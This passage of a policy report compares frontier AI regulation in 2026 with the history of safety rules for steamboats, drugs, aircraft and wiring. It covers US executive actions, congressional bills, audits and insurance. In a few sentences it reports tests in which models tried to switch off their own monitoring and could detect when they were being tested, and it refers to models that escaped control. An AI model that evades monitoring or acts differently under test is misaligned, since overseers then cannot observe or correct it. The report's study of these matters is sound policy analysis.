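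Under this report's definition, that is premarket approval. But most of the 31 risks in the standard concern the content a model produces, such as political subversion, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be dangerous if a skilled hacker used it. China has no general AI statute, although its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

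### The federal government's unpublished standard

The US federal government has gone furthest in controlling which models reach the public, without a statute written for the purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft said 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified benchmark.

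The order ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to both. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model more widely after officials agreed in July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could treat the framework as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank that often opposes the president, but the sequence of events supports its case. A White House official denied approving releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The legal basis for any wider licensing is weak. A Just Security article argued that courts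 would quickly block a mandatory permit system unless Congress had authorised it.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government finished the framework in August but had not released it in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. An unpublished standard may well stop a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it equally to every company, so this report does not count the framework as a binding safety standard.

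The White House has also obtained public promises. On 29 September the heads or founders of several leading companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". The text said that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord had no dates, but in early December the six companies that had signed it agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

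- By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

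On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the White House task force on AI told all developers to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. The task force said this was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that it named no penalty.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has passed none of the three serious frontier AI proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

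- The FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out.
- The MONITOR Act. Under Senator Adam Schiff's bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It too would use independent organisations to test models. OpenAI advocated licensing of this kind in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank.
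- The SAFE AI Act. This is still a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or sold them, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable if a model did something unintended that harmed a third party. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

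The SAFE draft is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties, though just one is a Republican. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Even if the next Congress passed it on its first day, most of the bill would not apply until July 2028.

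### The dispute over state laws

Congress spent much of 2026 arguing about whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. Developers and many Republicans prefer one national rule to a different one in each state, and in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reported. Opponents included some conservatives, such as Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

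The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that if a federal law cancelled state rules on its first day, no rules would be in force until the federal ones were ready. A federal system would need methods for measuring loss of control and certified assessors to apply them. Neither exists, and developing them will take years. The objection would be much weaker if state rules were cancelled only when the federal standards took effect.

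The version of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July was narrower. It would have stopped states from passing new frontier AI laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. By December, none of the three proposals would override a stronger state law. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version, so Trahan may have lost her most useful Republican ally over the change.

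### Standards bodies, auditors and insurers

Technical standards bodies have mostly written rules for how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and keep records. An outside body can certify compliance, but the standard sets no test result that a model must reach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary risk framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for the AI Act, but have concentrated on high-risk uses such as hiring and have missed their deadlines.

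Outside auditing exists, but developers largely control it. They usually grant access through private contracts and can influence what auditors examine and publish (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that reports this, proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth was feasible in January 2026. Auditors hired in December 2026 will therefore probably work at the first or second level.

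One contributor to *Frontier AI Auditing* works at UL Solutions, the commercial descendant of Merrill's electrical laboratory. Two others work at the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that has written a standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company combines testing agents with insurance against their failures. Fire insurers did something similar for wiring, but here the customer is usually a business that sells or uses an agent, and the tests do not cover the training of the underlying frontier model.

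Large insurers have been more interested in excluding AI losses. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle the exclusion requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry AI cover. Like the steamboat insurers before them, insurers that exclude AI losses have little reason to pay for tests.

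### Which steps came before serious harm

The American company frameworks of 2023, Europe's AI Act and California's SB 53 were all written before any AI catastrophe, based on forecasts, laboratory tests and smaller incidents. Trump's June order also came before a catastrophe, although it was prompted by Mythos, which demonstrated what a model could do before anyone had used the model for a major attack.

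The House "kill switch" bill, the October reporting demand and OpenAI's new safety rules all followed incidents. The FRONTIER Act only partly fits this pattern. Its sponsors introduced it in the same month as the OpenAI hack, which may have affected the timing, but *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the bill's core to the draft they had published seven weeks earlier.

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. Governments and companies were reacting to models that had escaped control but done little damage, which is unusual among the products examined here.

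### The five dates for frontier AI

| Date | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | October 2020: GPT-3 | |
| First known harm | April 2025: death of Adam Raine (cause disputed) | |
| First written standard | July 2023: promises to the White House | July 2023: China's Interim Measures, about a week earlier |
| First law | September 2025: California's SB 53 | August 2023: China; August 2024: EU |
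| First binding safety requirement | January 2026: SB 53 takes effect | August 2023: China, mainly for content; August 2025: EU |
| Proof of safety before sale | None | China, mainly for content |

Utah has required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI since 2024, but SB 53 was the first American statute aimed at the most capable models. The first American written standard came less than three years after the first sale and almost two years before Raine's death. The first binding requirement came just over five years after the first sale and nine months after his death. If the 2023 death involving a less capable chatbot counts as the first harm, the written standard followed the first harm by a few months.

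## What the historical cases suggest for frontier AI

Frontier AI can do two kinds of harm, and the older cases apply to them differently. Everyday harms, such as scams, bad medical advice and dangerous conversations with troubled teenagers, mostly affect one person at a time. Catastrophic harms, such as an engineered epidemic or a model that escapes human control, could kill many people at once, but none has happened yet.

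### Features that went with early standards

The table applies six features from the older cases. "Faster" means that the feature makes an early safety standard more likely.

| Feature | Everyday harm | Catastrophic harm | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can trace the injury to the product | Mixed | Slower | Moderate |
| Inspectors can measure the hazard | Faster | Slower for numerical limits | Moderate |
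| Someone pays for losses and can impose rules | Slower | Slower | High |
| The industry gains from public trust | Faster | Faster, but for mild rules | Moderate |
| An agency already exists | Slightly faster | Slightly faster | Low |
| Draft laws are ready | Little effect | Faster after a shock | Moderate |

The record of Adam Raine's conversations shows what ChatGPT wrote to him, though OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. The dial painters' doctors had less evidence than this. A catastrophic fault could stay hidden much longer, even in a model that millions of people already use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which models tried to switch off their own monitoring, and evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them.

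The same problem makes catastrophic risk hard to measure. Testers can count how often a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, but they have no unit for the risk of loss of control comparable to the roentgen for radiation. Some rules can still be written before the risk can be measured. Radiologists wrote useful advice on shielding before they had a unit of dose, and a developer can protect its models from theft or report accidents without measuring how dangerous the models are.

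The clearest sign of delay in setting safety standards for frontier AI is that nobody outside the industry both pays for the losses and writes the rules. Insurers are trying to exclude AI from their policies, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt any company that had agreed to cover it. A government could partly fill this role as a customer, much as the Navy did for radium paint in 1940. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier models they buy.

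Public trust, by contrast, gives companies a reason to want regulation. Brundage and colleagues argue that without outside checks, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. Airlines had this problem with the barnstormers, and some AI companies now want regulation for a similar reason. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for binding rules modelled on aviation. But companies that want a law do not necessarily want a strict one, and a law can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but cautions against using them to entrench American laboratories.

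Agencies and draft bills did little to start the process in the older cases, so they deserve less weight. Together, the features suggest early voluntary standards and disclosure laws, and a long wait before any rule requires developers to prove a model safe. AI's history so far fits this pattern, but that is weak confirmation, because anyone filling in the table in December 2026 already knows that history.

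### How early to write rules

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic AI risk, and then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Bommasani and colleagues begin with the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific review. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, and they look to history for ways to handle it.

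Bommasani and colleagues' best examples are cigarettes and oil. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger while they publicly stressed doubt, and the first federal rule, a one-line warning on the packet, came only in 1966. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the company described such forecasts as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the law should make AI developers disclose what they know about risks and let outsiders check it. They do not accuse AI companies of the same motives; their argument depends only on the seller knowing more than the public, which is clearly true of frontier AI. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after they published, also relies mainly on disclosure.

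Their third example, the internet, is much weaker. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues say that researchers had warned about such weaknesses long before, and that policymakers missed their chance to build security in.

In a review for the Internet Governance Project, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller criticised this part of the draft under the heading "Really Bad History". The draft placed the missed chance to regulate around 1975, before the internet's basic protocol existed and ten years before the network that brought it to universities. Its main evidence was a 1976 article that blamed computer crimes on badly organised operating systems. Mueller thinks that regulators in 1975 would have guessed wrong about most of the problems, and that telephone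 companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue. In his view, nobody can usefully anticipate a technology's effects more than three or four years ahead.

Mueller is right about 1975, and the final version of the California report kept the claim anyway. But three or four years is enough for most of the rules now under discussion. Developers' frameworks cover abilities the developers expect in the next model or two, and the biologists of 1974 worried about experiments that laboratories could already do. In 2025, before Mythos, Mueller also wrote that frontier models had not been a "game-changer" for malware or other familiar harms.

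Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives a different reason for having waited. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected that AI might eventually help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know how best to test for either. A detailed law could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so the company supported disclosure first. He now says that Mythos has settled the matter and that governments should be able to block unsafe models. This sequence is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic, which sold models under light rules during those years.

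### What to require

*Certified Safe* (2024) opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide and suggests that the United States may be in a similar quiet period before an AI disaster. It proposes premarket approval for large models, based mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, estimates what it will be able to do, and obtains permission to start.
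2. During training, the regulator lists the conditions for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

The elixir is a good precedent for making the seller prove safety, but its safety was easier to test than a frontier model's. A simple animal test would have exposed the poison, while *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of conditions for a safe model, or reliable experiments for testing them. Approving models without such tests could resemble the steamboat law of 1838, which required inspectors to certify boilers but didn't define a safe boiler.

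A 2026 law review note used steamboats and the 1906 drug law to criticise SB 1047. It argued that the bill, like the 1838 Act, left crucial details for later. It also compared the bill to the 1906 rules on labels, because the bill covered models based on the cost and amount of computation used to train them, not on what they could do. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained with about 3 per cent of the bill's computation threshold, yet it outscored frontier models only a few months older. The note also cited Britain's red-flag law as a warning against acting too early.

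The historical cases offer conflicting lessons about detailed rules. Such rules fixed the failing regulation of steamboats in 1852, but they also held British motorists to the pace of a man walking ahead of them. The difference is probably who could change the rules. The 1852 Act created a board of engineers that began adding rules before the law even took effect, whereas British drivers had to wait for Parliament. An AI law could likewise require testing but leave the list of tests to a technical body.

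The rules that worked best in these historical cases specified the product itself, including the strength of boiler plate, the thickness of wire and the design of steering columns. Early laws on speeding drivers and false labels left dangerous products on sale. Most of the cases therefore contradict Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who argued in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that governments should regulate what a technology does, not the technology itself. His example was the railways, where he said governments regulated rates and workers' safety, not tracks and switches. His advice suits harms that depend on how a customer uses a model, such as unfair hiring, much better than it suits a model that can break into computers on its own.

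### Whether strict rules need a disaster

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV about a conversation with the head of a leading AI company, whom he did not name. The executive thought the likely futures were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would make governments regulate. Russell said other chief executives had told him privately that they wished they could stop.

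Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, warned in November 2026 that an AI catastrophe like Chernobyl was only a matter of time (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). His prediction could be correct even if the executive is wrong about regulation.

The European Union and California have binding rules on catastrophic AI risk, and no catastrophe came first, so the executive was wrong if he meant any binding rule. Connecticut limited cars' speed after very few deaths, and Congress regulated X-rays from televisions without any documented injuries.

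The claim is stronger if it means proof of safety before sale. Congress adopted three early rules of this kind, and each came within nine months of a disaster:

- Vaccines and antitoxins, 1902: 22 children had died of tetanus.
- Aircraft, 1926: a Navy airship had broken up, killing 14 men.
- New drugs, 1938: Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed about 105 people.

Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern in politics, and the airship had little to do with the rule that followed. There are also exceptions outside Congress. The National Institutes of Health banned the riskiest gene-splicing experiments before anyone was hurt, but the ban worked through research grants. China tests chatbots before release, mainly for forbidden content. The Commerce Department cut off public access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it relied on export controls, not on a general duty to prove safety.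 The executive's pessimism about an American statute that requires such proof is reasonable.

He was probably wrong about how large a disaster is required. Chernobyl forced the evacuation of a city, but the deaths of 22 children were enough to prompt reform in 1902. The far deadlier *Sultana* explosion led to no major reform for years.

Brundage and colleagues also observe that oversight in other industries often began only after major disasters, but they want AI to avoid this pattern. They call for auditors and developers to agree now on access, testing and publication, because early norms influence what later laws can realistically demand. The history of electrical wiring supports this view, since cities made the insurers' wiring rules legally binding. An executive who thinks only a catastrophe can bring about oversight has less reason to help set these norms, which makes it more likely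 that oversight will wait for one.

### How far AI moves during a delay

Perhaps the most common objection to these comparisons is that AI changes too fast for them. "We can't afford to take 30 or 40 years," Russell said (Fortune, 2023). Bommasani and colleagues make the same point using the example of seat belts. They think society has only a fraction of the time for AI that it had for cars. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the federal government began requiring belts in new cars in 1968.

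Bommasani and colleagues and *Certified Safe* both estimate that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fourfold a year. If that continues, it will grow by a factor of 4^*t* during a delay of *t* years. In a delay of nine months, the time between the elixir and the 1938 Act, it would grow by a factor of 4^0.75, or about 2.8.

Computation is only a proxy for ability, so the last column compares each delay with a change in ability itself. Amodei writes that AI models could barely program four years ago and now write most of the leading AI companies' software. The last column shows each delay divided by those four years.

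| Delay | Years | Growth in training computation | Delay ÷ 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle* explosion to steamboat law | 0.2 | 1.3 times | 0.05 |
| Elixir deaths to drug law | 0.75 | 2.8 times | 0.2 |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most duties | 1.5 | 8 times | 0.4 |
| Drug bill, 1933 to 1938 | 5 | About 1,000 times | 1.25 |
| Aviation bills, 1919 to 1926 | 7 | About 16,000 times | 1.75 |
| First car sales to federal design rules | 72 | No meaningful figure | 18 |

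A law passed within a year of a disaster would still apply to models much like the ones that caused it. If a bill took five years to pass, as the drug bill did, models would have changed by more than the whole change Amodei describes. Even the 18-month wait in the SAFE draft would be twice as long as Congress took to respond to the elixir.

The growth rate comes from estimates made in 2024 and 2025. Nobody can sustain it for decades, because training costs have also been rising steeply. Over shorter periods, the figures may understate how much AI systems improve, since developers also find ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation.

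The objection holds for ordinary legislation, but the length of the delay can change. Congress took 73 days to pass one steamboat law and 27 years to pass the first general food and drug law, and the difference was mostly political. China regulated chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release. Governments and companies can also slow AI down, as biologists slowed their own research in 1974. By November 2026, Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had backed Amodei's call to slow AI, according to a Channel 4 News report linked in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

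### Other objections to the comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She found that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly, because we can learn from why a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI. The differences below therefore limit what we can conclude from the older cases, but the cases are still relevant.

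**A first disaster might be too large to learn from.** Steamboat builders could learn from repeated explosions, but an engineered epidemic might leave no chance to try again. Smaller incidents can provide some of that experience, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want a system for reporting them. They also point out that people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. Still, we would learn little about epidemics from a thousand reports of bad chatbot advice. The objection mostly holds, and it makes waiting for a disaster a worse plan for AI than it was for boilers.

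**AI is general-purpose.** One model can write software, give medical advice and help a criminal, whereas a car or a drug has a narrower use. Mueller concludes that regulators should write separate rules for each use of AI, such as flight control. Electricity was general-purpose too, and a single code covered the wiring whatever the customer plugged into it. Separate standards for irons and toasters came later. AI could likewise have one set of standards for models and others for their uses. Brundage and colleagues argue that fixing a fault in a frontier model improves every product built on it. The comparison is imperfect because wiring had two main dangers, fire and shock, while nobody has a full list of the dangers of AI.

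**Software crosses borders.** Steamboats and aircraft also moved beyond the reach of any one state's laws, and Congress solved the problem with national rules. No legislature can make laws for both the United States and China. A government with a large market can still set terms for foreign companies that want to sell there, as the European Union does. Those terms don't help once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can copy them, so no agency could recover a published model the way the FDA recovered almost all of the elixir.

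**Military rivals may resist limits on AI's abilities.** Preparation for war sometimes speeds up a safety standard, as when the Navy pressed for a limit on radium in 1940. But that limit protected factory workers without making the Navy's instruments any worse, whereas a limit on AI's abilities could deprive a country of a weapon. Hatz describes a closer parallel, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Later treaties succeeded when both sides saw a benefit. The United States also had some success in sharing nuclear safety methods with its rivals, though the more complex methods required more trust. Rivals may therefore agree on preventing AI accidents long before they agree on limiting what their models can do.

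**Early rules may lock in the wrong design.** The 1838 steamboat law required crews to open a valve that could make an explosion more likely, and Britain's red-flag rules stayed in force after the engines they were written for had gone out of use. The training computation thresholds in AI laws will also become outdated. California's threshold is ten times Europe's, but if the computation used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold in about 20 months. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want officials to be able to update thresholds or replace them with better measures. The National Institutes of Health updated its gene-splicing guidelines in a similar way.
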